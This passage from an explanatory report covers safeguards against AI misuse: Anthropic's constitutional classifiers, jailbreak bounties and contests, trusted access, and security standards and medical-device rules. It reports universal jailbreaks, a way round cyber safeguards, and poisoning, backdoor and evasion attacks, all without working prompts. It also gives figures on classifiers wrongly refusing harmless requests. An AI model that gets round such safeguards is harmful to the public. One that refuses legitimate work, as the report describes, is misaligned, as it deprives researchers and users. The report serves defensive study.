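The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report, and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One seemed to, but only because faulty software kept sending text after the classifier had triggered.

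The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it unusable as a product. For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues added many more rules about harmless content, used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86 per cent of automated jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The 86 per cent is not comparable with the earlier 14 per cent, because these attempts differed in kind from the testers' prompts and the researchers had kept only those that worked on an unrestricted model.

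The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. Harmless questions about chemistry were refused more often. When the improved method covered all four kinds of weapon, the system wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic, so wider coverage seems to increase wrongful refusals considerably.

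In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a version of the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Software told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week, though it could have updated them in normal use.

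### A cheaper successor

Further testing showed that the output classifier could miss answers that look harmless by themselves but are dangerous as replies to a particular request, because it checked the answer without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that checks the request and answer together. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute to run.

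To save money, the researchers then split the checks into two stages. A cheap first stage screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it never refuses a request itself.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it generates text. For each token, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. It has the same form as the TrojAI formula for detecting backdoors from a model's weights. For one mid-sized model, the probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

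Fitting the probe to labelled examples is difficult because two answers may open with the same harmless sentences before one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards one half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not stop an answer.

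The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, which gave nearly equal weight to the probe's score and a separate classifier's score. The researchers compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if one attack method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Live traffic refused |
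|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

This measure cannot be compared directly with the earlier fall from 86 to 4.4 per cent. In a separate test on recorded attacks, about 1.4 per cent got past the probe when it was used alone.

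Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1 per cent to computing and that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 per cent. The 87 per cent figure compares the new refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent published in 2025. But the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic in the 2026 comparison, which makes the fall about a third.

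The gain in security is also uncertain. Testers spent 1,736 hours and about 198,000 queries on the final version and found one serious weakness. If it were no stronger than the first design, they would have expected to find about four, but there would still have been about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. They found no universal jailbreak. Bounty hunters also found none in the two-stage design without the probe, but outside experts with automated tools broke that design after a substantial effort.

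### Why most alarms are false

Very few people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier detects 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, or about 105 for each harmful one it catches. Halving the rate of false alarms would still leave about 53 harmless requests flagged for each harmful one caught.

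The operator may be justified in withholding an answer because of an alarm alone, since most of the people affected lose little, but a person needs to review the alarm before the operator closes someone's account or calls the police. Reviewing all 10,000 alarms at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, so the operator needs a way to decide which to review first.

Account history can help distinguish misuse from false alarms. A harmless user who sends 100 requests a month would trigger an alarm about once every ten months. If false alarms occurred at random, that user would trigger three or more in a month less than once every 6,000 months. Someone who makes 20 harmful requests would trigger about 19 alarms.

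However, false alarms tend to recur for the same users. A toxicologist may set off the classifier every week for the same innocent reason, and would then look more suspicious than a cautious criminal. Checking who owns the account can settle such cases, and it makes a ban harder to evade because a banned user cannot simply register again under another name. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that vetting users and verifying their identity can make monitoring more effective.

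### Blocked researchers and trusted access

The people classifiers obstruct most are often those with good reasons to ask, such as vaccine researchers and security staff. The main remedy is to give vetted organisations a less restricted version of the model. Anthropic's 2026 models are an example of both the problem and the remedy.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model under two names. Fable was for everyone, and Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of organisations. When Fable's safeguards flagged a request, a weaker model answered it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this applied to certain requests about cyber security, biology, chemistry and copying models. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless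 requests.

Soon after the launch, the US government imposed export controls in response to a report of a way round the cyber safeguards. Anthropic said that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution, but it still trained a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that this classifier stops the method in over 99 per cent of cases. The figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop methods that nobody has reported yet.

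In August Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on a programming benchmark by about five points, on tasks unrelated to cyber security.

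The current versions, released in November, keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cyber security and biomedical research to apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Other developers also screen in stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI systems from 2025 whose first filter flagged sensitive topics, such as biology, for closer checking.

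Vetting cannot rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen password, so vetted customers are still monitored. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This could be a problem for a hospital that has promised its patients confidentiality. Anthropic plans an alternative in which the monitoring software checks data that stays on the customer's own systems.

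When Anthropic blocks a request to Fable, it passes the request to a weaker model and notifies the user. A hospital that has tested only Fable for a medical task does not know how good the weaker model's answers are. It should test both models, especially on questions about poisons and infections.

### When the guard and the model fail together

Classifiers like Anthropic's are language models too, so they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Suppose the model's refusal training and the classifier each miss 5 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.25 per cent of attacks get past both. If they always fail on the same attacks, 5 per cent get past both, as many as would succeed without the classifier.

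Cunningham and colleagues give a partial answer by comparing how different classifiers scored the same attacks. The probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. Anthropic adds that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers.

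But these results only compare the guards with one another. The probe reads the internal values of the model it protects, so it can't detect a dangerous request if nothing in those values marks the request as dangerous. The separate classifier and the model it guarded were both versions of Claude. A classifier from an unrelated family of models might fail on different attacks.

### Open weights and filtered training data

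None of these controls protects a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards and run it without an account that anyone could monitor. Classifiers therefore reduce misuse only while the most dangerous abilities are confined to models that developers run as a service.

For models with public weights, the developer can instead filter out training data that is useful mainly for causing harm. A model that never learned how to make a nerve agent cannot reveal how, whatever the prompt, and this protection remains when someone copies the weights. Filtering is more dependable than trying to remove the knowledge after training, because researchers have recovered information that a model had supposedly unlearned.

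Vassilev and colleagues note that filtering harmful material out of training data can make a model worse at generalising and at recognising harmful content, and a classifier needs to recognise such content. Filtering can also remove useful material, such as a text on how a poison acts, which may help a murderer but also helps the doctor who treats the victim. A user who already has the removed material can still supply it in a prompt or through further training.

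Screening probably works less well against hacking than against chemical weapons, because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it. Vassilev and colleagues suggest also strengthening the targets, for example by using AI to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, who can use it this way.

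## A baseline standard for AI security: ETSI EN 304 223

Most of the defences described so far deal with one kind of attack, such as poisoned data or hidden instructions. A hospital or bank also has to decide which defences it needs, who is responsible for each, and how to keep them working once the system is in use. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard for this purpose. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three bodies the EU recognises as makers of European standards. The standard covers AI systems intended for real use, including generative AI, but not those that academics build only for research.

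ETSI EN 304 223 grew out of British and American advice. In 2023 the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA issued guidelines for developing AI systems securely, and the UK government later wrote a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security. Hundreds of organisations and government departments commented on these documents, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). In April 2025 ETSI (2025) published a technical specification with 13 principles, divided into 72 items that an organisation can track. Standards bodies from more than 30 European countries then reviewed the text, and ETSI adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. The UK government plans to update its own code to match, as the British trade association techUK reports in *ETSI sets out new European standard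 to strengthen AI cyber security*.

### "Shall", "should" and the thirteen principles

ETSI standards use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and do not allow "must". To claim conformity, an organisation has to work out which of the standard's roles it holds, meet every "shall" addressed to those roles, and keep enough evidence to convince whoever checks. It can still claim conformity if it does not follow a "should".

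The standard has 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations. They are spread unevenly over the principles:

| Phase | Principle | Main demands | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness | Train staff in AI security according to their jobs | 4 of 5 |
| Design | 2. Secure design | Assess risks before building, vet outside components, limit permissions | 8 of 9 |
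| Design | 3. Threats and risks | Analyse threats and pass on those the developer cannot fix | 5 of 7 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | Make it possible for people to oversee the system | 1 of 5 |
| Development | 5. Assets | Keep an inventory, track versions, protect sensitive data | 6 of 7 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | Control access, separate development from live use, plan for incidents | 5 of 6 |
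| Development | 7. Supply chain | Justify poorly documented components, repeat evaluations | 6 of 6 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | Record data sources, publish hashes | 3 of 6 |
| Development | 9. Testing | Test before release and before deployment | 2 of 6 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication | Tell users how the system uses their data and how it may fail | 4 of 5 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates | Supply security fixes, or a plan for when none is possible | 2 of 4 |
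| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | 1 of 4 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal | Delete or hand over data and models securely | 2 of 2 |

Six provisions cover testing, and only two of them are mandatory. Developers must test what they release (5.2.5-1), and operators must test a system before deploying it (5.2.5-2). ETSI only recommends using independent testers (5.2.5-2.1).

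Many of the other requirements remove opportunities for an attacker before anyone finds a specific weakness. If a model can read both text and images but the customer needs only text, the developer has to manage the risk from the unused ability (5.1.3-1.2). Developers must build and adjust models in separate environments, and non-public training data may exist only there (5.2.2-3). An intruder who breaks into the live system should therefore find none of this data to steal.

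### Who does what when a hospital buys a triage model

Suppose a hospital buys a model that uses symptoms and vital signs to estimate how urgently each patient needs a doctor. The company that built the model is the developer, and the hospital is the system operator. The standard also defines a data custodian, who controls permissions for the data and is responsible for its integrity. The hospital's records department would be the custodian of its patient records, and the developer or its data supplier would be the custodian of the original training data.

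| Role | Duty | Provision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Record how it obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | 5.2.4-2 | Shall |
| Developer | Include each source's address and the date of collection | 5.2.4-2.1 | Should |
| Developer | Publish hashes so that others can verify the model's components | 5.2.4-1.2 | Shall |
| Developer | Control access through its programming interface, for example by limiting the rate of queries | 5.2.2-2 | Shall |
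| Developer | Tell the operator about threats it cannot resolve | 5.1.3-2 | Shall |
| Operator | Keep an inventory of its assets and how they depend on one another | 5.2.1-1 | Shall |
| Operator | Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems | 5.1.2-6 | Shall |
| Operator | Log the actions of the system and its users | 5.4.2-1 | Shall |
| Operator | Be able to restore a known good state | 5.2.1-3.1 | Should |
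| Operator | Tell users about unresolved threats | 5.1.3-2 | Shall |
| Data custodian | Ensure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data | 5.1.2-5 | Shall |
| Data custodian | Protect sensitive data from unauthorised access | 5.2.1-4 | Shall |

Several of these duties apply to more than one role. For instance, developers and custodians also have to keep inventories, and developers share the duty to limit permissions. The custodian's power to set permissions comes from the definition of the role in clause 4, not from a numbered provision. ETSI recommends but does not require that developers check whether they have built in the controls the custodian specified (5.1.4-4).

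A hospital can take on the developer's duties without meaning to. ETSI defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model, so a hospital that fine-tunes the triage model on its own patients' data holds all three roles. It then has to keep an audit trail of the adapted system's design (5.2.4-1) and train its technical staff in secure AI development (5.1.1-2.2).

Patients are harder to place in the standard's categories. End-users are the people who use the system, here nurses and doctors. The standard defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by the system or by decisions based on its output. This may be a drafting mistake, but read literally it leaves a patient who waits four hours because of a wrong score in neither group, since that patient is directly affected. The hospital must warn nurses about an unresolved threat, but the standard does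 not clearly require it to warn patients.

### How the duties fit together in an incident

Suppose the triage model's developer trained it on a public medical dataset, and researchers later discover that somebody altered the dataset for two weeks last spring. The developer can tell whether it downloaded the altered version if it followed the recommendation to record the collection date, but it may not be able to if it recorded only the source, as the mandatory provision seems to allow.

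If the developer cannot fix the model quickly, it has to inform the hospital, and the hospital has to inform its staff. The hospital's inventory should show which other systems depend on the model's scores. Both organisations must already have created and tested incident management and recovery plans (5.2.2-5), and the hospital's disaster recovery plan must account for attacks aimed at AI (5.2.1-3). If the hospital kept the logs long enough, they should help it find patients who may have received wrong scores.

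Restoring an earlier version of the model helps only if the developer trained that version on clean data, and a model poisoned before its first release has no such version. For triage, the safe state might be a paper procedure that nurses have practised recently.

When a corrected model is ready, the developer must notify the hospital of the update (5.4.1-1). The hospital must tell staff before changing models (5.2.3-4) and re-run evaluations on the new one (5.2.3-3).

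The standard does not specify who leads the response. It recommends that the developer and operator help users during an incident, and that contracts with users set out the process (5.3.1-3). The US has not settled this either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 400 participants, after which NIST listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's new official term for AI.)

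### Outcomes without methods

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". No known method makes a system withstand every attack, and ETSI does not specify how often a system must resist attacks to meet the requirement. NIST's identity guidelines, by contrast, set maximum error rates for face comparison. Two suppliers of triage models could therefore both claim conformity, even if one had trained its model to resist manipulated inputs and the other had only checked that blood pressure readings were plausible.

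The lack of detail is partly justified, because the standard has to cover chatbots, fraud detectors and image generators, and a list of approved techniques would soon be out of date. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) partly fills the gap with practical examples for each provision. One of its scenarios is a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and schedules appointments. The guide was written for the April 2025 specification, but the provision numbers are the same. An organisation can conform to the standard without following the guide. In January, ETSI (2026) announced plans for a separate report on generative AI that will be more prescriptive where necessary.

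Provision 5.1.3-1.3 gives operators further discretion. They must apply controls to the risks they identify, but may take into account the cost of implementation "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Some allowance for cost is unavoidable, since a hospital cannot spend its whole budget on securing one model. But the hospital decides how much risk to tolerate, and its patients suffer most of the harm if it tolerates too much. The standard sets no minimum level of protection that operators must provide regardless of cost.

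Provision 5.1.3-4 asks organisations to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls. It does not specify the comparison, which is probably with ordinary software. This warning fits the evidence on evasion, poisoning and prompt injection better than the statement by Scott Cadzow, chair of the responsible ETSI committee, that organisations "can have full confidence" in AI systems as a result of the work.

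ETSI also leaves gaps by recommending some measures instead of requiring them. An operator must keep logs, but ETSI only recommends analysing them for signs of an attack (5.4.2-2). A developer must document its system, but ETSI only recommends giving the documents to the operator (5.2.4-1), so a developer could conform while keeping most of its documentation to itself.

The hospital's own duties partly address this. It must assess the risks of any outside component (5.1.2-4), and if it chooses a poorly documented model, it must justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier existed (5.2.3-2). It must also apply mitigating controls (5.2.3-2.1) and share the justification with its users (5.2.3-2.2). A hospital that takes these duties seriously has a good reason to demand the supplier's documents before signing a contract.

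### Who checks conformity, and when the standard binds

ETSI's method for assessing conformity is in a companion document, TS 104 216, which the standard describes as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against its provisions. In January 2026, techUK said the document was still in development.

European standards normally leave open who checks that a product complies. *European Standards and conformity assessment*, from CEN, another of the three recognised standards bodies, sets out a neutrality principle under which the supplier, the purchaser or an independent body should each be able to assess whether a product meets a standard. For the triage model, the developer could declare conformity itself, the hospital could inspect the developer's evidence, or either could hire an outside assessor. The developer's own declaration is the cheapest option and gives the hospital the least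 assurance.

Some provisions are easy to check. For example, an assessor can confirm in minutes that a developer has published hashes. It is harder to check whether a system can "withstand" attacks, because the result depends on which attacks the assessor tries and how many must succeed for the system to fail. Two assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions unless they share a test method.

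ETSI's earlier standard for internet-connected consumer devices also states outcomes, and a separate specification describes how to test for them. Germany's federal cyber security office considers that the specification makes test results comparable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. However, weak passwords are much easier to test for than resistance to evasion.

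An assessment can also go out of date when a developer retrains its model. ETSI recommends, but does not require, treating a major update as a new version that needs fresh security testing (5.4.1-2). In January ETSI (2026) introduced a separate specification, TS 104 008, for automated and continuous assessment of AI systems that change. It covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security.

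EN 304 223 is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation connected with it. ETSI presents the standard as a way to support the EU AI Act's cyber security provisions, but a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is responsible for the standards meant to underpin that law.

A contract is the more direct route. The hospital could make conformity a condition of purchase, name the provisions that matter most to it, and make some recommendations binding. For a triage model, it would make sense to require the training-data documents, independent testing and a new security test after every major update. Under the standard, an operator that works with an outside provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the standard (5.1.2-7).

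### NIST's control overlays

The US approach starts from NIST's SP 800-53, an existing catalogue of hundreds of security controls for all kinds of computer systems. A companion document sorts these controls into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An overlay adjusts a baseline to a particular use, and NIST is writing overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

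Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. It planned to issue full drafts of that overlay and an introductory volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). After an update on 20 October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the concept paper and the outline. NIST renamed the project in that update because an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

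The outline, NIST (2026), shows how an overlay would work. One of its examples is control AC-06, least privilege, which NIST adapts for predictive AI as follows:

1. It marks the control as part of the moderate baseline, so an organisation that has adopted the baseline should already apply it to its other systems.
2. It applies the control continuously, from training through to maintenance, and expects the necessary permissions to change along the way.
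3. It leaves the requirement as it is but adds guidance on what counts as a user. Models, data pipelines, software services and AI agents need minimum permissions just as employees do.
4. It suggests giving each training pipeline, each service that runs the model and each monitoring agent its own identity, and limiting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computers.
5. It links the control to numbered attacks in NIST's taxonomy.

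In the hospital, the service that scores new patients could be allowed to read the current patient's record but not to change the training data. An attacker who took over that service could not use it to poison the next version of the model. If the scoring and training programs shared one account, the attacker would get the permissions of both, and the logs might not show which program had made a change.

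ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 has the same aim, but NIST's version gives engineers more practical detail. It is still mild, since NIST writes only that organisations "consider" separate identities, and none of the outline's 11 worked examples changes the wording of the requirement. Only the control on vulnerability scanning gets a more specific rule, which is to scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. NIST lists 48 more controls and control enhancements for possible inclusion, including penetration testing, differential privacy, provenance, output filtering and fail-safe procedures.

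The overlay also assumes much more than ETSI's standard does. It is of little use until an organisation has a working security programme and the whole moderate baseline in place. A triage model whose failure could kill patients may belong in the high-impact category, which would call for additional controls. NIST has said it will reconsider the assumption of a moderate baseline. Neither of the outline's two worked examples, predicting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants, is medical.

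The attack codes may also change. The outline refers to the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, but on 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new one that focuses on attacks against agents. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile is more general than the overlays. It applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. An organisation could use the Profile to set its priorities and the overlays to choose specific controls. ETSI has mapped its standard to the Profile, which should save some work for suppliers that sell in both Europe and the United States.

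### ISO/IEC 27090

An international standard on the same subject, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, appeared on 14 October 2026, according to the Serbian standards body. Work on it began in 2022. It applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI, and explains the consequences of attacks on AI systems and how to detect and mitigate them.

ISO/IEC 27090 is organised by attack, whereas ETSI organises its provisions by stage of the life cycle. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. One annex maps the attacks to the life cycle and to the assets they endanger. Another covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, which could suit hospitals with confidential records.

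The document provides guidance, so it is less suitable than EN 304 223 as a list of contract requirements. A hospital could use it to understand a threat and use ETSI's provisions to assign the work. ISO27001security criticises it for largely disregarding accidental failures and insiders, so a hospital would need other guidance for a faulty update to its triage model or an employee who misuses access to it.

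## Medical devices: what EU and US rules require

ETSI's standard is voluntary, but a company that sells medical software has binding security duties in both the EU and the United States. Suppose a company's software checks brain scans for signs of a stroke as soon as they are taken, and alerts the hospital's stroke team if it finds any. Brain tissue dies quickly without blood, so an attacker who made the software miss strokes could leave patients disabled or dead. In the EU, both the AI Act and the medical device rules apply to this software. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

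### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main product requirements apply to high-risk systems. Medical software is high-risk if the device rules cover it and require an outside body to assess it. Manufacturers had long asked whether the Act should apply to devices, which already had their own regulation. A political agreement in May 2026 confirmed that it does, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The stroke software is high-risk because the device rules require an outside assessment of software that informs such serious decisions.

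The central duty in the European Commission's *Article 15* is to design a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The manufacturer must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, for example as the share of strokes the software detects and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, such as a damaged image file, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate interference.

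Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. It names five problems specific to AI:

| Problem named in the Act | What it could mean for the stroke software | A possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone changes the labels on training scans so that one kind of bleed counts as normal | Hashes and provenance records |
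| Model poisoning | The company builds on a downloaded image model that contains a backdoor | Signature checks and backdoor scans |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | An intruder on the hospital network alters scans before the software reads them | Signed images, adversarial training |
| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider works out whose scans were in the training data | Differential privacy, query limits |
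| Model flaws | The model relies on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images | Tests on scans from other hospitals |

Where appropriate, the manufacturer must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. A manufacturer that only trained its model to resist altered scans, and had no way to detect an attack or recover from one, would therefore struggle to show that it met the requirement.

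The measures must also be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which the law firm Lewis Silkin reads as an element of proportionality. Suppose adversarial training would make the stroke software harder to fool but lower the share of strokes it detects from 95 to 93 per cent. Hospitals that use it on 1,000 stroke patients a year would miss 20 more strokes, even if nobody attacked them. The company could reasonably leave the model unchanged and have the scanner sign each image instead, so that the software rejects altered copies. Signing would not help if the intruder controlled the scanner, and the Act does not specify how unlikely that must be before the company may ignore it.

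### How the Act fits with the device rules

A notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products, checks the AI requirements as part of the medical device assessment, so the company does not need two separate assessments. The company can also manage AI risks within its existing risk and quality management systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly to reduce this overlap. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies for medical devices may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions. After that they need a designation under the AI Act, though one application can cover both laws where the device rules provide for it. The 18 months end in January 2028, about six months before the company's AI duties begin, so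 a shortage of designated bodies could delay its certificate.

By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must also specify where device makers can skip requirements of the AI Act because the device rules protect people at least as well. The requirements it may limit include Article 15, but the case for limiting paragraph 5 of that article seems weak, because the device rules require information security in general terms and do not mention poisoning or adversarial examples.

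The Omnibus also restates that a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. This applies only as far as the system's declaration of conformity covers Article 15's requirements. The stroke company can't use this rule, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

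### When the duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to two dates. For uses listed in the Act itself, such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services, the rules apply from 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, including the stroke software, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, so the company has an extra year.

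A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a device before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. If it makes a significant design change after that date, it must meet all of them. This gives the company some reason to put off improvements, including a redesign that would make the machine learning model harder to attack. Few companies can leave medical software unchanged for long, though, because the scanners and hospital networks it works with change.

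### The unfinished European standard

Companies usually show that they comply with EU product law by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write to support a particular law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal duties it covers. The draft standard for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements is prEN 18282.

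CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the draft that went out to national standards bodies in May. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft's scope closely follows the list of attacks in paragraph 5, and it offers "objective criteria" for judging technical solutions. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, the draft leaves out conventional cyber security and is not specific to any sector. The stroke company will therefore need other standards for areas such as passwords and encryption, and will have to work out itself what the criteria mean for brain scans.

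DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a public enquiry that ended on 15 July 2026, and no result appears to be public yet. If the result is positive, the standard may skip the usual formal vote, an exceptional measure that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted to speed up AI standards. Comments from the enquiry would then be held over to the next version, so the first could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

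Until the Commission cites the standard, the company has no presumption of conformity and must convince its notified body with its own risk analysis and test results. It can use ETSI EN 304 223, ISO/IEC 27090 or the draft standard to organise that evidence, but none of them has the legal effect of a harmonised standard. If standards are late, the Commission could also adopt common specifications, technical rules that give the same presumption.

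### Section 524B: the US statute

The US duties are already in force. Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* applies it to any "cyber device", which contains software, can connect to the internet and has technical features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Anyone who applies to sell such a device must:

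1. submit a plan to find and deal with vulnerabilities that appear after the sale, including a procedure for disclosing them;
2. have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supply updates and patches;
3. give the FDA a bill of materials listing the device's software components;
4. meet any further requirements that the FDA sets by regulation.

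The statute's bill of materials covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, but the statute does not mention AI, training data or model weights. The stroke company might therefore list every software library it used without naming the downloaded model it built on, even though that model could contain a backdoor.

In October 2023 the FDA added section 524B to its "refuse to accept" checklist, which it uses to turn away incomplete applications before reviewing them in full. Won and Shapiro (2023) had announced the change that April in *It's the Law Now*.

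### What the FDA recommends

Most of the detail is in guidance, which does not bind manufacturers. The current version of the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026, replaced one from June 2025. It uses "should" for recommendations, as ETSI's standard does, and a manufacturer can use another approach if that approach satisfies the law.

The FDA interprets the statute broadly, so a device with a USB port counts as able to connect to the internet even if the manufacturer never intended it to. The agency recommends that an application describe the whole system around the device and explain how the design would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once. The stroke software would need such an explanation if hundreds of hospitals received its updates from one server.

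The agency also recommends several kinds of security testing, including penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. The report should state who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, how long they worked and what they found. If an outside firm did the work, the FDA asks for its original report, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to leave out embarrassing findings. Testing should continue after release, for example once a year.

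These recommendations are not law, but they can affect whether a manufacturer can sell its device. Stroke software usually reaches the US market by the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer's further data were inadequate, the agency would probably find the software not substantially equivalent, and the manufacturer could not sell it by that route.

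### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft published for comment in January 2025, deals directly with attacks on models. The FDA put the final version on the lower-priority list in its plan for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and does not appear to have published it by early December. The draft refers manufacturers to the FDA's 2023 cybersecurity guidance, which the agency has since replaced twice.

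The FDA lists seven AI risks that an attacker could cause or worsen:

- data poisoning
- model inversion or stealing, which includes model extraction
- model evasion
- data leakage
- overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it copes badly with new patients
- model bias, including biased behaviour that a backdoor sets off
- performance drift, in which accuracy declines as the input data change

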